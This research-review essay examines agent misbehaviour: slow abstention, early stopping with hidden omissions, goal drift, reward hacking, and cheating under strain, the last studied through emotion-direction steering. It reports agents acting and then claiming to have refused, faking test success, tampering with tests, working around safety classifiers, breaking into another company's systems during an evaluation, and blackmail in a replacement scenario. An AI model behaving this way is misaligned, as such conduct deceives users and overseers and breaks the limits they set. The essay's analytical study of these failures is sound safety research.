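Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENTABSTAIN* that agents tend to be slow to decline tasks, whereas a general preference for doing less should also make them quick to decline. They built 263 pairs of tasks, with one detail changed between the two versions in each pair. The agent should do the task in one version and refuse or ask a question in the other, for example because a necessary detail is missing or two records conflict.

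Across 17 models, agents were correct in 80.6% of cases where they should act and 59.1% of cases where they should hold back. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap in the other direction, at 91.7% for acting and 43.6% for holding back.

An agent could fail to hold back because it was too lazy to check for problems, but that doesn't explain most of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged during the work. In 74% of those failures, the agent had already seen the warning in a tool result and continued anyway. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

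The 21-point gap overstates how eager the agents were to act, though. In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no critical action but never told the user it was declining. Liu and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure, since the user doesn't know what happened, but most of the gap would disappear if it counted as restraint. These silent halts also look more like early stopping than overeagerness. The agents failed to hold back at all in 19.7% of runs, and in another 2.6% they acted and then claimed to have refused.

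Apparent-success-seeking explains the mixture better than laziness does. A grader who looks only at the result would see a finished booking as success and a refusal as failure, so an agent that has learned to look successful would go ahead with the booking. The same agent would stop early on a long task with parts that nobody checks. But this explanation could fit too much, because almost any behaviour can look like success to someone. It would be in doubt if agents often stopped early and clearly listed what they had left out, or if they skipped parts whose absence any user would notice immediately.

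### Possible causes of early stopping

Long outputs cost more, so developers often penalise them in training. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders used to favour long answers because they seemed thorough, and that developers then pushed models to be more concise. If they push too hard, he says, models start doing less than users asked for.

A length penalty is much more harmful when graders miss omissions. Suppose the rest of a task is worth *v* points, a grader notices its absence with probability *q*, and the extra length costs *c* points. Finishing the task pays only if

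*qv* > *c*

If leaving out part of a task loses 10 points when the grader notices, and the extra length of including it loses 3, then finishing scores higher with a grader who always notices. If the grader notices only 20% of the time, leaving the part out loses 2 points on average, which is less than the 3 lost by finishing, so training rewards the model for stopping early. It does so even more strongly if a visible failed attempt would lose more points than an omission.

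Fu describes an example that fits this account in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. While training and evaluating coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a few easy tests of their own, and declare the task finished when these passed. Fu cites a simpler case from Google DeepMind, in which an agent wrote a test requiring a function to return an empty list when given an empty list, then wrote a function that always returned an empty list. Fu found that forcing agents to continue, or training them on better examples, helped a lot. Forcing them to continue would work whatever the cause, so its success is little evidence about why they stopped.

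Agents may also stop early because running out of context meant failure in training. Many training setups may have ended a run when the context window filled up, or replaced the history with a summary that lost important details. An agent would then learn to finish before that point. This would explain the timing in Opus 4.5, but not why a model would hide the reason.

Long tasks also give an agent many chances to stop by mistake. If it has a probability *e* of wrongly deciding that it is finished at each of *k* points, the chance that it stops early is

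1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*

If a model had a 1% chance of wrongly stopping at each point where it could stop, about 40% of runs with 50 such points would end early, as would about 87% of runs with 200. Wrongly continuing usually just adds a few steps, so users would notice only the early exits. But we wouldn't expect random mistakes to cluster in the parts of a task that are hard to check, where Greenblatt found most of the omissions.

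The most direct way a model could inherit this habit is by imitation. In human writing, people often cut corners, call something a good place to stop and blame a lack of time. When a model with no deadline gives time constraints as its excuse, the excuse probably comes from such writing. But as with the excuses in Howe and Carroll's experiment, the model could have learned the wording from human text and still be stopping early because training rewarded it.

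| Possible cause | When agents should stop early most often |
|---|---|
| Length penalty | When the remaining work is long, even if someone will check it |
| Graders who miss omissions | When nobody is likely to notice the missing part |
| Running out of context | When the window is nearly full |
| Many chances to stop | When there are many decision points, regardless of what remains |
| Imitation of human shirking | When people would find the work dull or unpleasant, including in base models |

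The most useful test would be whether agents skip work because they expect nobody to notice. Researchers could repeat the 80-file task and tell the agent in half the runs that a program would check which files it had opened. If the cause is a length penalty, a full context window or random mistakes, the agent should skip about as many files either way. If it opened more files when it expected a check, that would suggest it learned to skip work from graders who missed omissions, or from imitating people who work harder when someone is watching.

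A training experiment could distinguish between imitation and reward as causes. Researchers could give copies of one base model the same tasks and length penalty, but check all the work of some copies and only part of the work of others. If the fully checked copies later finished tasks without supervision and the others did not, the difference would have come from reward. If imitation were the cause, both groups would stop early, and more often on dull tasks than on interesting ones of the same length and difficulty. That pattern would connect early stopping with the aversion to tedium described in the previous section.

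For now, the most plausible cause of early stopping is a combination of graders who miss omissions and pressure to keep outputs short. Together they explain both which parts of a task agents skip and why their reports hide the omissions. No experiment has yet shown that agents stop early because they dislike the work.

### Whether newer models still do it

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a probability of about 70% that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about 45% that it would be almost completely gone. He was more confident that early stopping would improve than that overselling would. Both forecasts concern tasks as difficult for the new models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

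Some later evidence is encouraging. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card (a developer's safety and capability report) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Agents can also work for much longer. In Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), Cherny said that Opus 5 could work for days or even months, and described an agent that spent 11 days translating a codebase from one programming language to another after a single prompt. We can't tell from successes like this how often agents give up.

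The June system card also describes continuing problems. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's review of 886 sessions inside Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. By September, the more noticeable problem was sometimes too much determination. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers to complete tasks, which a general trait of laziness would not predict.

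Models were still stopping early in November. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for when a turn ends before the work is done. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. That rate comes from one type of test and is weak evidence about ordinary use. A model may also quit because it judges that it should not do the research, rather than to avoid work.

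Eight months into the forecast year, the problem looks unlikely to be almost eliminated, but it could still be greatly reduced. The improvement in honest summaries is larger than any reported for early stopping, though no single test has compared the two. Greenblatt expected the reverse. Testing newer models on his original projects would not settle the forecast, because those projects are easier for them. A fair test would need reviewers who check every part of the work, and projects hard enough that newer models complete them about as often as Opus 4.5 completed the originals.

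## Goal substitution, when a means replaces the end

Goal substitution happens when someone sets out to achieve one thing and ends up pursuing another, usually without deciding to. Sometimes people come to value a sub-goal for itself. An official who enforces a filing rule because it keeps records accurate may go on enforcing it after it makes the records less accurate. Sociologists call this goal displacement, and it is a standard complaint about large organisations. A measure can also replace what it measures, as when hospital managers shorten the waiting list by refusing to put patients on it. A new goal can also push out the old one, as when a tenants' charity accepts a grant for job training and gradually becomes a training provider.

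People can game a measure without changing their own goals. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a reward for each rat tail, but residents cut off the tails and let the rats live. The residents had probably never cared about the officials' goal and were responding sensibly to the payment. In contrast, the goal itself has changed for a teacher who once cared about learning and now cares only about test scores.

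### The intrinsification hypothesis

In 2023, AI safety researchers described how an AI system might come to value a means for its own sake. They called this "intrinsification", because an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with something else, becomes an intrinsic one. Their human example was money. Nobody is born wanting it, but it so often comes before something pleasant that getting it can become rewarding even for someone with nothing to buy. Reinforcement learning might have a similar effect if gaining resources or power often preceded success in training, and the system might then keep seeking them when they no longer helped.

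This hypothesis is about learning, so it applies most directly to training, when a model's internal connections change. Those connections normally stay fixed while an agent works on a task, so the agent can change only through what builds up in its context. The experiments on goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, measure that kind of change.

### From profit back to emissions

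Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, looked for early signs of intrinsification in a stock-trading simulation. The main experiment had four steps:

1. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, made the agent a portfolio manager at an invented hedge fund. Its overall goal, which the researchers call the system goal, was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in.
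2. The prompt told the agent to begin by maximising profit and ignoring emissions, until the fund managed $5 billion. A fund of that size could supposedly make large environmental investments, so profit was a means to the system goal.
3. The agent traded for profit for 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 quarters. The researchers had fixed when the fund would reach its target, but the agent had to look up the figure and notice.
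4. Over the next ten quarters, the researchers measured whether the agent had gone back to minimising emissions.

The profitable companies were the heavy polluters, so the agent could not serve both goals at once. It began the last step with over 95% of its portfolio in profitable stocks. The longest profit phase averaged about 91,000 tokens. In a harder version, the agent also received emails and news articles favoring profit during the last step, but none contained an instruction to change its goal.

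An agent could drift by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell them. To measure drift by action, let *b* be the share of its available money that the agent put into low-emission stocks in a baseline run with no profit phase and no pressure, and *e* the share in the test run. The score is

*b* − *e*, or 0 if *e* is larger

If the agent invested 80% of its money in low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, it scored 0.2. Drift by inaction is the share of the agent's final portfolio in polluting stocks, minus the same share in the baseline. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

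Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift by action in all 240 runs and showed only slight drift by inaction in the hardest conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks without pressure, but it sold fewer of the old ones as the profit phase got longer. GPT-4o also drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted most, and it did so substantially after 16 quarters even without pressure.

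Agents drifted more through inaction than through action across models and conditions. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents may share a human tendency to treat actions and omissions differently. A simpler explanation is that the agents may have kept polluting stocks because no later message reminded them to sell. The instruction to sell was only in the system prompt, whereas each quarter's message listed stocks to buy and the agents received repeated reminders to invest their budget.

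Another version of the experiment had 30 quarters of pressure and no profit phase. When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted, with action scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, had the highest scores in the profit version. Adding a few sentences that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. If a stronger reminder is enough to restore a goal, the agent had probably been treating it as one consideration among several rather than abandoning it.

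### Why longer detours caused more drift

Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the effect of a long profit phase on drift. To check whether the system prompt had become too distant, they replaced the whole phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most drift scores were much lower. They also tested whether the agent's more complicated portfolio was responsible. When they erased the context after the profit phase but kept the portfolio and system prompt, drift no longer rose significantly with the length of the phase.

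Arike and colleagues also kept the simulation's messages but replaced everything the agent had written or done with random text. Drift then rose with the number of nonsense turns. An agent that continued the nonsense could not use its trading tools, so it scored as if it had abandoned its goal completely. Random text contains no goal for an agent to come to value, so the drift in this version must have come from continuing a pattern. The models most prone to this also tended to drift more in the original experiment, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

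In the final experiment, the most stable agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the least stable, GPT-4o mini, swapped trading histories from the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted by action for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were also too small to be conclusive.

### Drift inherited from another agent

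*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) developed the swap into a full experiment with newer models. It used the same simulation but usually made profit the system goal, with messages arguing for the environment. The drift score was 0 if all the money was in stocks that fitted the system goal and 1 if it was all in the others. Unlike the earlier score, it was not cumulative, so an agent that had drifted could return to 0.

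Under 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while every newer model showed little or no drift. The researchers then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o mini's drifting runs for ten more quarters, still with profit as the system goal. Several models that had resisted the pressure in their own runs continued investing in low-emission companies.

They did the same with runs that began with a temporary emissions goal. GPT-4o mini traded through that phase and for ten quarters after it should have switched to profit, and then another model took over. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then continued from its own history after the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to low emissions. The table shows which models consistently returned to the right goal within ten quarters or, in the last column, adopted the new one.

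| Model | After GPT-4o mini's drift under pressure | After its failed switch, 16-quarter first phase | After its failed switch, 32-quarter first phase | After its own history, with the goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | No | Yes |
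| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

Results marked "no" cover a wide range of behaviour. After the pressure runs, Qwen3-235B and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal, while the reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. The results also varied a lot between runs, and each condition had only about ten. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are better evidence of how drift happens than of how common it is now.

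How often a model followed its system prompt did not predict whether it would resist the influence of another agent's history. Menon and colleagues asked the models for profit in the system prompt and then for low emissions in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, but was one of the models most affected by another agent's history.

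The researchers also tested agents in a simulated emergency room. The system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages about deaths and bad publicity pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most newer models followed the system prompt, and inherited drift was much weaker than in the trading task. Only Qwen3-235B clearly stayed off course after GPT-4o mini's drift under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash did so after a failed switch. The difference between tasks may arise because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The emergency room is also an awkward test of whether agents keep to a goal, because many people would prefer that they treat the sickest first.

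### Imitation or a new desire

Intrinsification does not explain inherited drift well. The models that took over had never pursued low emissions in that run, so they could not have come to value low emissions by pursuing them. The environmental arguments had not persuaded them either, since the same models had ignored such arguments for 30 quarters. The main difference was that the context now contained a long record of decisions favouring the environment, and the models continued that pattern.

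In the runs where the switch failed, most models also named the correct goal. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. In one transcript from a run without inherited history, Qwen3-235B called two such stocks "prime candidates for sale" and then kept them because it had no explicit orders to sell. An investor who had come to care about emissions would have bought more low-emission stocks.

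Some of the inherited drift could be a consistency effect, rather than simple copying or a new desire. The other agent's decisions apparently appeared in the context as the model's own earlier turns, and in the latitude experiment, a model favoured an earlier answer only when that answer seemed to be its own. But the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped following its own history as soon as its goal changed, yet still followed GPT-4o mini's. A version of the experiment that labelled the history as another agent's would help to separate consistency from copying.

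An agent might also reasonably treat the history as evidence about its instructions. If a manager has bought green stocks for years without objection from the fund's owners, the owners may not mean "maximise profits" literally. Ambiguity did matter for GPT-5 mini, which recovered fully after the pressure runs only when the prompt said that the goal applied to existing investments as well as new money.

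These experiments also did not test whether the drift was stable across situations, as a motive would be. Researchers could let an agent inherit a history of low-emission trading and then ask it to choose an office building or a delivery company for the fund. If the agent had acquired a desire for low emissions, it should favour the greener option there too, whereas the effect should mostly disappear if it was continuing a pattern of trades.

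Models learn to continue patterns during pretraining because doing so helps them predict text. But they would learn this from any text with regularities, even if none of the writers had ever confused a means with an end. The context explanation therefore accounts for most of this drift without a motive inherited from people.

Models are less likely to keep to an assigned goal when they already favour the competing one. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that put one value ahead of another, such as speed ahead of security. The code contained comments in favour of breaking the rule. GPT-5 mini showed little drift when the rule put security first, but when speed came first, it went from no violations to breaking the rule every time by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted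 towards security and privacy in two of the three conflicts, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy.

If the agents had only been continuing patterns or giving in to pressure, they should have drifted about equally in both directions. Instead, the comments seem to have brought out preferences the agents already had. Those preferences probably come largely from post-training, in which developers teach assistants to protect private data and write secure code. A value the agents held before the task began replaced the old goal, so a means did not become an end here either.

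### Sub-goals in ordinary work

Agents can also get stuck on a sub-goal when nothing is pushing them towards another goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify an actress and then find out something else about her. Its first search gave her name, but it ran three more searches on the same film. In a system with several agents, an agent that checked answers kept rejecting ones that were already good enough. That looks a lot like an official enforcing a rule for its own sake, though the checker may just have been a poor judge of the answers.

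Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to monitor such agents and intervene when they lost track of the overall goal. Its interventions raised scores by an average of 6.66 points across seven sets of questions, with less than one intervention per task. An agent that had come to value searching for its own sake should have been harder to redirect. But the interventions could also have helped by supplying better ideas, so the gain does not show that the agents only needed a reminder of the goal.

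### When passing the check becomes the goal

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. It is closely related to the apparent-success-seeking described in the previous section, which also puts looking successful ahead of succeeding. Nolan reports an extreme case, made public in July 2026, in which two OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems without human direction. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that the company might hold the answers to the test.

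This resembles a student breaking into an office to steal an exam paper for the sake of a grade, and human writing contains many such stories. It also resembles the case of Hanoi's rat catchers, who were paid for each tail. A model rewarded for passing tests may never have had the developers' goal, in which case the measure did not replace anything.

Models often seem to know what the real goal is even when they pursue a substitute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), notes that agents sometimes cheat against explicit instructions even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets, much like managers with quarterly targets. The models broke ethical, legal or safety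 constraints in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, depending on the model, and some later judged their own conduct to be unethical.

### Human text or reward training

The best evidence that reward training causes much of this behaviour comes from two models with the same pretraining. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that had honest solutions but also allowed shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9%. Because both models had learned from the same human text, that text cannot explain the difference.

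Thaman points out that the two models differ in their whole post-training, not only in reinforcement learning. The paper's reported rates for DeepSeek-V3 on each type of task, 0.4% to 0.8%, are also inconsistent with the stated number of trials, since a single shortcut would come to more than 1%. The overall gap between the models is probably too large to be an error of this kind, but the breakdown by task needs an explanation.

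All 13 models took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, as an agent that cares only about passing would. If honest work passes 90% of the time on an easy task and 30% on a hard one, and a shortcut passes 60% of the time on both, such an agent would work honestly on the easy task and cheat on the hard one. People also cut corners on hard work, so the pattern is equally consistent with a habit inherited from human data.

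Experiments that follow models through training also suggest that reward contributes to cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate of cheating on a coding test rose from 0.04 before the experiment's training to 0.41 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 0.03 after training on examples, then rose to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. *SimHack* (2026), which analysed 325 reinforcement learning runs, found that the onset of detectable cheating depended on the training set-up and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to cheat.

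Learning to reward hack may also lead to more serious misconduct. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately produced a model that had learned to reward hack. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the resulting model's misbehaviour.

Models do seem to learn their excuses from human text, as Howe and Carroll's models may have done. In Thaman's tests, models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their shortcuts, usually as efficient or practical. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up results and explained that it was prioritising a valid submission "given time constraints". This model had no stage of training on example answers, so it probably learned the phrase in pretraining.

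Text can also affect how much a model cheats. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues continued pretraining several models on invented documents about Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other said it never did this, but neither contained demonstrations of reward hacking. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. Realistic post-training removed the worst effects and weakened most of the others.

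The documents were about an AI system, however, so we can't conclude that models learn to cheat from documents about people who cheat. A test of inheritance would compare models trained on documents about teachers, salespeople and managers who game their targets with models trained on matched documents about people who refuse to. It should also include reinforcement learning afterwards, because text may affect what a model learns from reward. Hu and colleagues found in one experiment that models trained on their first set of documents showed very little reward-seeking after ordinary post-training. When the researchers then put them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating, the models became much more reward-seeking than models that had not been trained on the documents.

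## Behaviour after repeated failure and under pressure

People are more likely to cheat when they are falling short of a goal, and strain can lead them to take shortcuts they would otherwise refuse. Language model agents sometimes do the same. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B after 23 failed attempts at a hard programming problem. The model wrote that it needed to "produce something that passes" and considered calling a forbidden function that returned the answer.

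An agent that cares only about passing would also cheat, so strain isn't needed to explain the cheating. But the evidence for strain is stronger here than for sunk costs or early stopping, because researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that resemble strain and have changed how often models cheat by steering along them.

### Models that sound distressed

Google's report on its own models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes episodes of simulated "panic" in Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played the video game Pokémon Blue. When its team's health ran low, the model repeated in its reasoning that it had to heal the team or escape the dungeon immediately. Its reasoning seemed to get worse, and it sometimes went for long stretches without using its route-finding tool, apparently having forgotten it. Viewers of the livestream noticed when this happened.

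These observations don't come from a controlled comparison. A team's health probably runs low most often in difficult parts of the game, where the model might have played badly anyway. The model's repeated reminders to itself to heal may also have crowded out other information in its context.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried to provoke distress in nine models by giving them tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejecting every answer, in conversations of up to eight turns. Another model rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or more, compared with under 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. In one response it apologised for "absolutely abysmal performance".

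A model can use distressed language without cutting corners, and the reverse is also true. The Claude models in this study produced only mild exclamations such as "ugh". But Anthropic researchers found a pattern for desperation inside one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and strengthening that pattern made the model cheat.

### Turning emotion words into directions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found such patterns in five steps:

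1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one-paragraph stories about characters with each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.
3. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on each story and averaged it from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
4. For each emotion, they subtracted the average for all 171 emotions, which left what was distinctive about that one.
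5. They removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral conversations, since these were unlikely to concern emotion.

If *a*ₑ is the average activity for one emotion and *ā* is the average across all of them, the direction for that emotion after the fourth step is

*v*ₑ = *a*ₑ − *ā*

The researchers then tested the directions on a large collection of documents that had not been used to make them. Each direction was most active on passages that fitted its emotion. The directions also responded to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active later in the model's processing.

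The next experiment tested whether the directions affect preferences. Claude chose between each pair of 64 activities in both orders, making 4,032 choices, which the researchers converted into Elo scores. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

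The researchers then steered the model by adding an emotion direction while it read half of the activities, and repeated the choices. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities started level, the model would favour one steered with "blissful" by about 3.4 to 1, and would favour the other over one steered with "hostile" by about 5.7 to 1. Across 35 emotions, the better a direction had predicted preferences, the more steering with it changed them (correlation 0.85).

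This is good evidence that the directions affect choices, but Claude only named the activity it preferred and never carried it out. The steering may also have changed how attractive an activity seemed, rather than anything like the model's mood.

### Steering a model on an impossible task

A later experiment in the same study used coding tasks that Claude could not complete legitimately. According to *Anthropic Found the Knob Behind You Are Absolutely Right* (2026), a commentary on the study, strengthening "desperate" raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. Weakening "desperate" or strengthening "calm" lowered the rate.

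The two ways of making Claude cheat produced very different reasoning. When the researchers weakened "calm", Claude wrote in bursts of capital letters, asked whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrated when the tests passed. When they strengthened "desperate", it cheated just as readily, but its reasoning was composed and methodical, with no sign of desperation.

Models can also use emotional wording without a matching change in behaviour. In a small test described in the forum post *ai emotions and aligned behavior*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning called a threatened penalty "torture", a word that did not appear in the prompt, but the post concludes that the model did not respond to emotional nudges.

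Sofroniew and colleagues also tested blackmail, using a scenario in which an AI email assistant that holds compromising information about a supervisor learns it is about to be replaced. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and that steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

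Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour that are modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and are produced by internal representations of that emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they found no lasting mood stored in its activity. The representations mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, although a model can follow a character's state over a conversation by attending to earlier text.

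Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" goes too far. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no comparable reorganisation in Claude. In their view, the study found representations of emotion concepts that influence output as any other information in the context might. They may be right about the word "emotion", but they accept that steering changed Claude's behaviour, and that causal effect matters more than the name for predicting whether an agent will cheat.

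### Failed actions left in the context

A simpler explanation for bad behaviour after failure is that the failures are still in the context. Wang, An and colleagues tested this in *The Cost of Failure* (2026) with Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% of the time when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. Harder tasks could explain this difference, as they could for the long failed runs of coding agents.

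The researchers therefore paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and added one, two or three failed actions that left the simulated household unchanged. In other copies of the same runs, they added neutral turns of matching length. Every copy continued from the same state with the same number of actions left. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original history.

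| Point in the run | Turns added | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra cost of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| A quarter | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| A quarter | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| Halfway | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| Halfway | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| Halfway | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

Failed actions did more harm than neutral text in every row, so length does not fully explain the harm. The extra harm did not rise steadily with the number of failures, which is some evidence against a build-up of strain, although three failures may be too few to tell. Deleting one failure improved success by 2.0 to 2.5 points and deleting two improved it by 13.6 to 20.0, but deletion also shortened the context, and the two ranges come from different sets of runs.

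The researchers did not identify the mechanism. The agent may copy its failed actions, as the context explanation predicts. In one example, a single unavailable action led to a loop of invalid ones. The failures may also distract the agent from useful information or put it into a distress-like state that makes it perform worse. The experiment measured success rather than cheating. It shows that failures in the context can lower performance by themselves, but it doesn't rule out strain.

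### Separating strain from bad examples

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They had three models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, going well or badly. The prompts forbade emotional language, and none of the stories involved cheating. For each model, they took the difference in average activity between the two kinds of story as a "task badness" direction.

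To check whether the direction responded to failure or just to large numbers, the researchers told the models that a fix had failed for the *N*th time and that the test had taken *M* seconds. Activity along the direction rose with *N*, levelling off after about ten failures, but did not rise with *M*.

They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating. In runs where it cheated, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's activity over the ten turns before the cheating. It barely rose in the other runs. After Qwen tampered with the tests, task badness fell almost to the level seen on a solvable version of the task. But no particular level triggered cheating, since 73% of the runs without cheating reached the level at which other runs had cheated.

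Without steering, Qwen cheated in 97% of runs on one such task. The table shows what happened when the researchers subtracted different directions at the same strength. They had also split task badness into a part that overlapped with 53 emotion directions and a part that did not, and scaled each part up to full strength.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Task badness | 39% |
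| Emotional part of task badness | 33% |
| Remaining part of task badness | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Hard task with steady progress | 77% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |

Qwen's failures stayed in its context throughout, so their text cannot explain why cheating fell. The large effect of the emotional part also suggests something more like distress than a record of failed tests. A random direction had no effect, but nostalgia reduced cheating by 14 points despite having no obvious connection with the task, so some of the other reductions may not be specific to strain either.

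Task badness may instead represent a judgement that the current approach is not working, without any distress. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in the smaller Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They built it from a game in which the model guesses a hidden rule and learns only whether each guess was right. Steering towards low values made the model abandon its line of reasoning more often. An agent with such a signal might cheat for the same reason it tries another method, as the calculation explanation predicts.

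The results for Qwen3.6-27B don't fit the simplest version of this account. At moderate strengths of steering, the model recognised that the tests were impossible whether or not it went on to cheat. Steering instead changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. Among runs that cheated, the first edit to a test came at a median of turn 45 without steering and turn 62 when the researchers subtracted task badness. Runs that did not cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the submission limit. Subtracting task badness therefore made the model more honest but no more likely to give up. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues rebuilt the value direction in this model and found it almost unrelated to task badness, though that could be because the two were built differently.

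At twice the steering strength used in the table, Qwen never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the failing test had passed. A model that mistakes a failing test for a passing one has no reason to cheat. Any experiment in which steering reduces misconduct to zero should therefore check that the model still interprets its situation correctly.

Results were weaker for the other two models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs with cheating. Subtracting task badness reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but subtracting one of the two random directions tested reduced cheating to under 1%, apparently because the model reasoned for much longer and solved more problems honestly. In Gemma 4 31B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating on an impossible coding task from 42% to 20%, while subtracting a random direction made no significant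 difference. Steering Gemma had no detectable effect on a business task where the rules did not clearly forbid copying a competitor's work.

The steering in the table was also about ten times as strong as the natural rise in task badness before cheating. The researchers therefore think that these natural changes account for only part of the cheating that occurs without steering.

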